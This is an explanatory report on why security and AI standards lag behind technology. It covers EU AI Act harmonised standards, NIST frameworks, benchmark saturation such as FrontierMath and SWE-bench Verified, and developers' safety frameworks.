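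If software buyers can't tell a secure program from one that only claims to be secure, they won't pay more for it, and a vendor can't earn back what it spends on security. A trustworthy rating would solve this problem, which is the best economic argument for evaluation criteria. But the rating has to be informative, and products rated under the Orange Book resisted attack no better than others.

The harm from weak security also often falls on people other than the system's owner. The National Research Council compared a careless computer owner to a polluting factory in a crowded district. In 2000, according to TaoSecurity's excerpts, Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram proposed treating vulnerabilities as pollution, with tradable credits like those for carbon. When Mirai took over cameras and recorders in 2016, the flood of traffic hit other people's services, so the devices' owners mostly had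 no reason to notice, and even a well-informed buyer would pay little to prevent it.

Anderson's favourite example of liability was cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered waves of fraud, although they spent more on security than American banks did. Anderson argued that the American banks spent their money more effectively because they bore the losses.

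Software makers have rarely had to pay for damage caused by flaws in their products, and when several companies supply parts of a system it can be hard to show whose part failed. *Economics*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook on security engineering, opens with the engineer Earl Boebert's conclusion that society increasingly needs software with strong evidence of security, and that "market forces are never going to provide it". His claim about markets seems too strong as a universal rule, because card companies imposed PCI DSS without a law. But they could make shops bear the cost, and fraud threatened their own business.

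### Rival agencies and rival standards

Buyers also wait when they can't tell which of several competing standards will win. A product that follows a losing standard may stop working with other products, so cautious buyers wait for others to choose first. If most buyers are cautious, adoption of even a good standard can stall.

Conflict inside government also slowed standards. The National Research Council complained of "internecine conflict" and too little money for civilian security. In 1990 a joint committee of NIST and the National Security Agency was working on four encryption algorithms for commercial use, including one for digital signatures. NIST reportedly preferred RSA, a published method that was already close to a standard in practice. The National Security Agency was apparently uncomfortable with that choice, and the work fell behind schedule. NIST did not publish a signature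 standard until 1994, and it used a different algorithm.

Vendors doubted that customers would want the new algorithms. Foreign competitors could sell DES, which people knew and trusted, and equipment using a replacement would not work with it. Vendors also expected buyers to distrust anything the US government had designed.

### The difficulty of measuring security

A committee could avoid many of these arguments if it could measure how secure a product was. Speed is easy to measure, which helped the database vendors agree on a test. Security is harder to measure because it depends partly on what attackers will think of next. If nobody has broken into a system, it may be secure, or attackers may not have been interested in it.

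Anderson's 2001 paper illustrates the problem with an attacker and a defender who test the same program. If the program has a million flaws and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average, an attacker with 1,000 hours a year will find about one flaw. A defender with 10 million hours will find and fix about 10,000. That is only 1 percent of the total, so there is a 99 percent chance that the attacker's flaw is still there.

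After making 10,000 repairs, the defender still has almost no evidence about whether the next attack will succeed. The numbers are invented, and real flaws vary a lot in how easy they are to find, which makes the defender's work more useful than the example suggests. Still, the example shows why a standard for a large system seldom states a result such as "resists attack". Committees instead specify things that an examiner can see, such as features, documents and procedures, and then argue about which of them matter.

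Poor measurement also weakens the case for adopting a standard. A manager can see its cost in the budget but can rarely point to a break-in it prevented. According to the National Academies' chapter, corporate security staff spent most of their time on insiders who misused the access their jobs gave them, such as two managers who tried to sell company data to a competitor and an employee who reduced customers' bills for a fee. Stronger access control would not have stopped those cases. Low demand for some products that security experts recommended may therefore have been reasonable.

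Improbable Research's *How much cybersecurity is enough to save the world* (2019) quotes an essay arguing that society has done well without good security and has not suffered any of the giant digital catastrophes that experts kept predicting. The essay credits a "chewing gum and baling wire" approach of patching problems as they appear, and concludes that "bean counters" understood the risks better than technologists did. The record to 2019 gives that view some support, although a lack of catastrophes so far is weak evidence about rare events.

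### When delay helps

Technology often improves while a committee debates a standard. In Simcoe's model, members keep proposing better designs, so some delay is efficient because it leads to a better standard. The delay becomes excessive only if members benefit privately when their own design is chosen and can't easily compensate those whose designs are rejected.

Huitema points out a limit of measuring delay, since the IETF could publish quickly by approving whatever arrived, at some cost in quality. A shorter process might have missed the late problems with TLS 1.3, for example. McQuistin and colleagues also tried to predict which RFCs people would use. Those that built on existing work and had clear requirements tended to do better, which supports letting a field settle before standardising it. However, the study had success labels for only 251 RFCs, and the correlation doesn't prove that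 waiting caused the success.

The Orange Book shows the opposite risk, since it locked in a model of security that most commercial buyers didn't share.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and products depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

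Shah and Kesan (2001), in *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies*, describe how Netscape, racing to release its first browser, invented web cookies, small files that let a website remember a visitor. Netscape meant each cookie to be readable only by the site that had set it. But a page can include parts supplied by other companies, and those companies could set cookies too. Advertising firms such as DoubleClick placed banners on many sites and used their cookies to follow people from one site to the next.

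The IETF began its own standard for cookies from a different design that was more careful with privacy, then switched to Netscape's because everyone already used it. The standard it published in October 2000 required browsers to refuse third-party cookies unless the user chose otherwise. Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers went on accepting them by default, and advertisers lobbied to keep it that way. When Netscape designed the cookie, few people could have predicted that advertisers would use it to track people, and by 2000 an industry depended on that tracking.

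Haste can also produce a standard that few people use. After a US senator proposed to regulate indecent material online, the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, began work in August 1995 on a system for labelling pages so that parents could filter them. It released specifications for public review by November. The consortium's director, Tim Berners-Lee, said the aim was to reduce the risk of government censorship. Shah and Kesan think the system helped its sponsors avoid regulation but gave websites no lasting economic reason to use the labels.

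### The cost of waiting

The main argument against delay is that harm builds up in the meantime. The National Research Council judged in 1990 that the market was not raising security fast enough to match the growth in threats. Every year without a standard also adds equipment that owners will have to replace later, as those with Triple DES systems found.

When a committee waits to learn more before setting a standard, a company often makes the choice first. Netscape's cookie design, for example, became the standard in practice while the IETF was still working on one.

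The two sides disagree about whether the harm from another year without a standard outweighs the benefit of a better design. Suppose that each year without a standard causes 4 units of harm, and that another year of work would cut the chance of standardizing a bad design from 30 percent to 10 percent. If replacing a bad design causes 10 units of harm, waiting a year prevents 2 units on average but causes 4, so the committee should publish now. If replacing it causes 30 units, waiting prevents 6, so the committee should wait. For security standards, nobody knows the yearly harm with much confidence, so both sides can choose estimates that support their position.

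Committees can limit the harm from a mistake by publishing a provisional document. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a committee can issue a Technical Specification when a subject is still developing. The specification can contain requirements, but it skips the enquiry ballot and needs only one eight-week vote. When the market need is urgent, a committee can issue a Publicly Available Specification, which needs only a simple majority. Committees may publish competing specifications, though buyers then have to guess which will last.

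The IETF's experimental RFCs serve a similar purpose. One of them proposed changes to how computers slow down when a network is congested. The IETF did not endorse it at first but published it so that people could try it, and the ideas later returned as a candidate for a standard. Publishing experiments this way works best where engineers can run them and see the result, but for a security rule they may have to wait for an attack.

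## How long are standards for AI taking?

The first harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act appeared in July 2026, three years and two months after the European Commission asked for it. That is quicker than most of the earlier cases, but this standard covers how a company should organise its work. Documents on how to test a model are further behind. The Commission had wanted the whole set by April 2025. The standards support rules that the EU postponed by a year or more, partly because of the delay.

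### The European request

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps the police. Many of these duties are performance standards. For example, a provider must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the Act leaves the details to harmonised standards.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. That June, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, according to the Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. The Commission sent its formal request for standards on 22 May 2023, almost 14 months before the EU published the final Act. The committee therefore started from a draft law that legislators were still changing.

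The request covered ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the rules). CEN and CENELEC had 23 months, until April 2025, to finish the standards. In September 2024 they told the Commission that the work was well behind schedule.

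The European Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025, after the first deadline had passed. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) kept the ten subjects, brought the technical requirements into line with the final Act, and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, 69 days later. CEN and CENELEC had up to two months to submit a revised work plan, so they could submit it as late as about a week before the new deadline.

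It is hard to believe that anyone expected them to meet this date. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they missed both deadlines. CEN-CENELEC's September 2025 presentation to national officials, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025), put the second deadline in August 2026, a year later than the Commission's decision did. It also correctly forecast the first standards for the second half of 2026.

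### Why the drafts were late

CEN-CENELEC gave three reasons for the slow progress in the same presentation. The subject was technically complex and nobody had written standards like these before, participants from more than 20 countries had to agree, and the high level of interest had brought in many experts who were new to drafting standards. The Commission accepted the first reason, describing the subject as "technically complex and novel" in its June 2025 decision.

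Some of the delay came from a choice not to build on existing international standards. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to use ISO and IEC texts only where they were compatible with the Act's definitions and aims. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, came out in December 2023, seven months after the request. But Smith recalls in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final Act. That September, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC.

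The quick standards of earlier decades mostly started from something that already existed. Europe partly gave up that advantage because the existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, lacks some of what the AI Act requires. A comparison in *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, shows that it does not cover reporting serious incidents to the authorities or communicating with regulators. Many of its controls are also optional.

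*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, offers another explanation. Many technical standards exist so that products work together, and a company can usually ignore them. The AI standards are also voluntary, but they show companies how to comply with a compulsory law. Agreement was hardest on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. This is what one would expect from Simcoe's study of the IETF, where drafting slowed as companies had more at stake in the result.

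Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. The Commission replied that drafting standards is a private activity based on consensus, and that its officials attend only as observers. It had earlier told the group that the department in charge held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

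On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The campaigners did not ask for faster work, and some of what they wanted could slow it further, because more balanced representation means more people to satisfy. CEN-CENELEC already listed the inclusion of many views as a cause of delay.

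### The fast track

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two organizations' technical boards adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national members then approved a draft at the enquiry stage, the committee could publish it without the final vote. Their comments at that stage would wait for the next edition. The boards wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

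Several members of the committee warned that this would weaken consensus, according to CMS. Their worry has some basis, because a national body could point out a real mistake during the enquiry and the mistake could still appear in the first edition. However, the drafts still went to the working groups and to public consultation, and the committee would start on the next edition straight after publication. We won't know whether the measures produce worse standards until people have used the standards.

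By July 2026 only one of the requested standards was ready. The table combines the status list in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) with the list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The first is from the national standards body that provides the committee's secretary, and the second is from Luxembourg's national standards body. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

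| Document | Subject | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved and published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Consultation open until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Consultation open until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Consultation open until 20 August |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency; human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | Consultation over; comments under review before a new vote |
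| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; datasets | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |

The drafts on bias and datasets had at most four months between the expected start of consultation and the end of the year, so it looked doubtful that they would meet the target, even without a final vote. On 21 October 2026, the European Parliament's researchers listed every requested standard except EN 18286 as still in development.

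### Postponing the law

The Act originally set two start dates for its high-risk duties. They were to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to systems built into products that already had their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying these dates to the standards. The duties would begin some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the member states dropped the link and made those two dates the fixed starting dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

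The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun. Parliament had adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. Their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and it appeared on 24 July in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The European Parliament's research note gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the Official Journal is more authoritative.

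In the regulation's preamble, legislators attributed the postponement to both the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities, and judged that keeping the original date would raise costs too much. So the postponement does not prove that the missing standards alone would have forced a delay.

Under the linked date in the Commission's proposal, a company that wanted the duties to start later had some reason to drag out the drafting, at least until the outer limit. A fixed date removes that reason and puts pressure on the committee to finish. But a provider may then have to comply without a standard to follow. It could work out its own method, or follow "common specifications", which the Commission can write as a fallback.

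The delay also lets more systems avoid the rules. The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The amended law clarifies that a provider can keep selling units of the same type and model. For the listed uses, new systems put on the market during the sixteen-month delay can therefore qualify for the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

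### What EN 18286 covers

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A quality management system is the set of policies, procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control its work. The standard applies to AI providers in any sector and covers how they design and check their systems, handle data, keep documents, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents.

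These are the subjects of Article 17 of the Act, and a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with that article, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports. The presumption began only when the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal, in an implementing decision that took effect on 14 October 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it reviews a standard after publication and before citing it. The review of this standard took about three months, although Commission officials had followed the drafting and reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Parliament or a member state can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

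The presumption doesn't cover whether a particular system is accurate, secure or fair. Articles 9 to 15 set those requirements, and none of them had a harmonised standard by October 2026. This affects makers of some regulated products, who may assess their own product instead of paying an outside body if they have followed harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, they can do so only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the Act's requirements for the system itself, and EN 18286 doesn't cover those.

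CEN-CENELEC wrote in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything". That is an overstatement, since the standard covers only one of ten subjects, but a company that has its procedures in place will find later standards easier to adopt.

The lags depend, as usual, on where one starts:

| Counted from | Counted to | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Request, 22 May 2023 | EN 18286 adopted, 12 July 2026 | 3 years 2 months |
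| Request, 22 May 2023 | Presumption takes effect, 14 October 2026 | 3 years 5 months |
| Proposal for the Act, 21 April 2021 | EN 18286 adopted, 12 July 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Proposal for the Act, 21 April 2021 | Presumption takes effect, 14 October 2026 | 5 years 6 months |
| Proposal for the Act, 21 April 2021 | Duties for listed uses, 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Proposal for the Act, 21 April 2021 | Duties for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

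The first row is the fairest measure of JTC 21's own speed, although the committee had existed for almost two years when the request arrived. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, in The Brussels Times, reports that European standards take six years on average and that the Commission plans to cut this to four. The article doesn't say when the six years start, so the comparison with EN 18286 is rough. EN 18286 was also the quickest of the set, so the average for all ten subjects will be longer.

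### No request for general-purpose models

All of this work concerns high-risk systems. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models, in a separate chapter that has applied since 2 August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write harmonised standards for that chapter. It pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice instead, but only a harmonised standard gives the presumption of conformity. If the process is counted from a request, it has therefore not started for frontier models in Europe.

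One argument for waiting is that the methods for testing these models are less settled than those for a quality management system. But if a request went out in early 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would arrive in spring 2030.

### The American and international record

In a law enacted on 1 January 2021, the US Congress ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks within two years. NIST released drafts in March and August 2022 and published the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, 25 days late.

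NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out where and how it uses AI, measures the risks, and decides what to do about them. Under "measure", it should choose suitable metrics, test its systems and record the results. NIST doesn't prescribe the tests or set a pass mark, so two companies can follow the framework and use tests of very different difficulty.

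On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to write a companion document on generative AI, which produces text or images, within 270 days. NIST published it on 26 July 2024, the day it was due. It could meet the deadline partly because it consults the public but does not need anyone's vote, and because the guidance was voluntary for companies. NIST had also moved faster on the federal security baseline once Congress set a deadline.

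ISO/IEC 42001 has no dated public call. ISO and IEC formed their joint subcommittee on AI in late 2017, about six years before the standard came out, but the subcommittee also had other projects, including a terminology standard published in 2022. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the approach of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI. Each organisation selects its own controls and is certified by an outside auditor. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for the certifying bodies, followed in 2025. Portail Qualité's July 2026 list has 44 published standards from the subcommittee and 48 in development.

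In January 2026, NIST released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare systems. The draft covers how to decide what to measure, pick a benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results. These details matter because the same model can get quite different scores depending on the tools and time the evaluator allows it. NIST does not say in the draft what score would make a model safe enough to release.

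The document was still an initial public draft when NIST's comment period ended in spring 2026. President Biden had asked for guidance on evaluating AI capabilities in an October 2023 order, two years and three months before the draft came out. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His administration asked NIST for evaluation guidelines again in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, six months before the draft.

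### The NIST centre that tests frontier models

The centre at NIST that prepared the draft also tests models. The Commerce Department announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The testers looked at whether the models could help with biological research, hacking and software development.

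On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute's stated aim had been to advance the science of AI safety. The centre's mission was to be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, and to concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome.

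Testing continued under the new name. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek weaker than leading American models and easier for an attacker to hijack. The centre had tested frontier models for more than a year before NIST published a draft on how to run such tests. After the 1988 worm, response teams were likewise at work three years before NIST published its first guide. Until guidance appears, each evaluator chooses its own methods, so outsiders can't easily compare the results.

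The change of mission may have caused some delay. Before the renaming, the institute had also been working on a guide to managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, which reached a second draft in January 2025. But the DeepSeek evaluation and the 2026 draft suggest that the technical work continued after the change.

### Documents about managing and documents about testing

The documents in this section are of two kinds, and they have moved at different speeds.

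| Document | Kind | Starting point | Position | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Managing | Law, 1 January 2021 | Published 26 January 2023 | 2 years 1 month |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing | Subcommittee formed, late 2017 | Published December 2023 | About 6 years |
| EN 18286 | Managing | Request, 22 May 2023 | Adopted 12 July 2026 | 3 years 2 months |
| prEN 18281, computer vision | Testing | Request, 22 May 2023 | Draft in July 2026 | Over 3 years so far |
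| NIST AI 800-2 | Testing | Presidential order, 30 October 2023 | First draft January 2026 | 2 years 3 months to the draft |

EN 18286 took about as long as the average IETF document in Huitema's 2018 sample and a year less than AES. The AI Act's first high-risk duties will take effect six years and seven months after the Act was proposed, close to the seven years and three months between the 1988 worm and OMB's requirement for incident response.

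Most of the finished AI documents, however, are more like ISO/IEC 27001 or NIST's 1996 principles than like AES. AES came with test data that shows whether a product works correctly. An auditor using EN 18286 can check that a company has a procedure for testing its systems and follows it, but the test itself could still be weak.

The division between the two kinds isn't complete. The ISO/IEC subcommittee has published standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI. But in July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed the subcommittee's general series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, as in development, along with a standard on measuring the accuracy of systems that process language.

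Management documents probably come first because committees can adapt them from older quality management standards, such as ISO 9001, which companies have used for decades. Rules about testing depend on how a model works, unlike a rule that someone must take responsibility for incidents. The Commission wanted both kinds of rule, and its request calls for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. The drafts meant to supply these, on accuracy, bias and datasets, were among those still unfinished in October 2026.

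## Can standards for frontier AI be revised as fast as the models change?

Two of the best-known benchmarks for frontier AI lasted 14 and 18 months before people gave up on them, while a normal ISO project takes up to 36 months. A committee that writes a particular test into a standard will therefore probably publish the standard after the test has stopped being useful. Rules that require a developer to keep records, report accidents or give outsiders access become outdated more slowly, because they don't have to name a test. Several faster documents from 2025 and 2026 consist largely of such rules, and they were finished sooner because they lack legal force, skipped formal ballots or both.

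### How long a test lasts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath in November 2024 because older mathematics tests no longer separated the leading models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. On 11 July 2025, Epoch added a harder set of 50 problems, called Tier 4. Most of its authors were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent weeks on a small piece of research and then turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. Epoch wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

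The outlet puts the best score at launch at about 5 percent. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave it as 6.3 percent five days after the launch, which would be three problems out of 48 if Epoch had already published two of the 50 as samples. In September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, or 40 of the 41 remaining private problems. It also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that leading systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also describes Tier 4 as saturated.

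After OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, Epoch AI used two AI models to pick out doubtful problems and mathematicians to check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* dates the corrected version to 12 June 2026. Across all four tiers, Epoch corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed 12, so 42 percent were either corrected or removed. In Tier 4, it corrected or removed 19 of 50. The corrected Tier 4 saturated after three months. A standards committee would also have had to consider that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

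SWE-bench Verified failed in a different way. OpenAI published this set of 500 programming problems in August 2024. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source project, and the model has to write the fix. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it no longer reported scores on the test and advised other developers to stop reporting them too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

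Faulty marking was part of the trouble. Engineers audited 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4 percent. Some tests rejected a working fix because it didn't use a function name that the problem never mentioned. The 82 faulty problems made up 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would have scored about 84 percent. The best score was already 80.9 percent.

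The other reason was that models had seen the answers. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Memorization can also hide the faulty tests, since a model that remembers the official fix can pass a test that would reject other correct answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

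Sometimes it isn't clear whether a test has saturated. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar puzzle environments. Astra scored 99.9 percent on it when running inside special software that rival developers could not use. On the test's standard set-up it scored 62.7 percent, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A standard that named ARC-AGI-3 but not the surrounding software would let developers choose between results about 37 points apart.

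Test makers do prepare replacements. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is dated 1 September, less than two weeks before reports that Tier 4 had saturated. The new test consists of 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, each requiring a proof that a computer can verify. Astra solved two of them, or 3 percent, on a budget of $300 per problem, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved five with larger budgets and repeated attempts, but Epoch does not count that result as a benchmark score. A pass mark set for the old test could not have been carried over to the new one, because Astra scored 97.6 percent on the old test and 3 percent on the new one.

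Replacement benchmarks are also getting more expensive. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking, argues that the usual kind of benchmark is obsolete. It used text-only problems that were easy to mark and that human experts could solve within hours and better than AI. Burnham thinks new tests have to drop at least one of those features, which takes more time and money.

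Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, describe a cycle in which saturated results create a constant need for new tests. The chance that a new benchmark will last more than a year is shrinking fast, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. There is some evidence the other way. Burnham credits GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with "remarkable staying power" before it saturated. Burnham's team also thinks AI can speed up the writing of tests, a subject of the podcast Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*

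### Putting a test into a standard

If a committee starts a 36-month project by choosing a newly released test, and the test lasts 14 months, as Tier 4 did, it will expire 22 months before the committee publishes the standard. On ISO's 18-month track, it would expire four months before publication.

Choosing the test as late as possible would gain the committee little. On ISO's 24-month and 36-month tracks, ballots and editing take about 13 months after the enquiry draft is finished. A test released the day the committee finished that draft would have one month of life left when the standard was published. ISO's members would then normally review the standard within five years, and four more such tests could come and go in that time.

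The 14-month figure may understate how long benchmarks usually last, because it comes from a test that drew attention for how quickly models beat it. Whether a benchmark has expired also depends on its purpose. FrontierMath ranks leading models, but a saturated version could still show whether a small, cheap model is good at mathematics.

An outdated test is a bigger problem when a developer uses it to argue that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous. Once the leading models can all pass the test, the developer needs another argument, for instance that its safeguards work. Tests of safeguards also become outdated, but because attackers invent new methods, and an old perfect score is little evidence that the safeguards will stop them.

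Duties to document, report or grant access avoid most of this. A developer that must record which tests it ran and what they showed still has that duty after every test has been replaced. A duty to report accidents depends on what happened, not on a test score, and an evaluator with a right of access can use whatever tests are current. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, relied on such duties. It required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, explain in it how they used national and international standards, and report serious safety incidents to the state. As with management standards, a developer can meet all of these duties and still run poor tests.

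### Specific or abstract

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (July 2026) argue that standard-setters have two bad options. They can revise specific requirements as fast as the technology changes, or they can keep requirements abstract, with phrases such as "state-of-the-art", and give users and auditors little guidance. Their report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, was written by people from insurance, AI companies and universities, and is about insuring AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision.

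By one estimate, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. During a 36-month standards project it would double nine times, a 512-fold increase. The trend is not reliable that far ahead, partly because the best-known measure of it has saturated, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. But even if the doubling took eight months, the increase would be about 23-fold.

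The authors compare how four documents deal with hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact:

- ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, doesn't mention them. Its closest control tells an organisation to define and document its own methods of checking a system.
- NIST's companion document on generative AI names the problem and recommends ways to measure and reduce it, all of them optional.
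- The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI covers invalid output in general and points to further resources.
- AIUC-1, a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, prescribes particular safeguards and certifies only systems that pass tests by an outside party.

AIUC-1, the most specific of these standards, is also revised most often, with a new version every quarter. NIST takes years between revisions, and ISO probably takes five. Trout and colleagues found no revision schedule for STAR for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 can go unrevised for so long because it leaves out the things that change.

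Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, disclose that they work for the company that maintains AIUC-1. They concede that the standard is rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target". A company with no national members to consult can easily publish every three months, but publishing that often doesn't show that each revision is an improvement. A customer who passes in one quarter may face different requirements in the next.

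### Faster routes

The European code of practice for general-purpose models is the most developed alternative to a formal standard. Drafting began on 30 September 2024, and the independent experts appointed by the Commission to lead it published the final text on 10 July 2025. That was ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May, but the process took only nine months, while EN 18286 took 38 months from request to adoption. Hundreds of people commented on the drafts, but the experts did not need the approval of national standards bodies in a vote.

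The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was quicker to write than a harmonised standard, but following it doesn't give developers a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. They can rely on the code to show that they meet the Act's duties until a harmonised standard exists. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Commitment 8 of the code covers who inside a company is responsible for managing the most serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets only that commitment and includes a checklist for the part that most needed clarifying. It came out on 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the code, so measuring the lag only up to the code's publication leaves out those months.

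NIST's "zero drafts", which it announced in March 2025, are meant to shorten the formal process. NIST collects views, writes as complete a draft as it can, and offers the text to a standards body as a starting point. In July 2025 it published an outline for a zero draft on testing AI systems. A zero draft could save much of a working group's writing time, but the 13 months of ballots and editing would remain. People who missed NIST's consultation would also join the committee after others had settled the document's structure.

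ISO's fast-track procedure lets members vote on an existing standard without redrafting it. The British code of practice for information security became an ISO standard this way. The procedure requires someone to have already written and tried a good standard, and nobody has yet done so for the missing documents on testing frontier models.

ISO's lighter documents, Technical Specifications and Publicly Available Specifications, could come out sooner, but they carry less authority. ISO normally reviews a Publicly Available Specification after three years, which is more than twice as long as Tier 4 lasted.

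Frontier developers also write their own rules, called safety frameworks. Each framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping to build a biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger safeguards, or to a halt, if a model develops them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Their first major revisions came after 13, 16 and nine months respectively, so these frameworks are among the few documents revised about as fast as benchmarks become outdated. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025.

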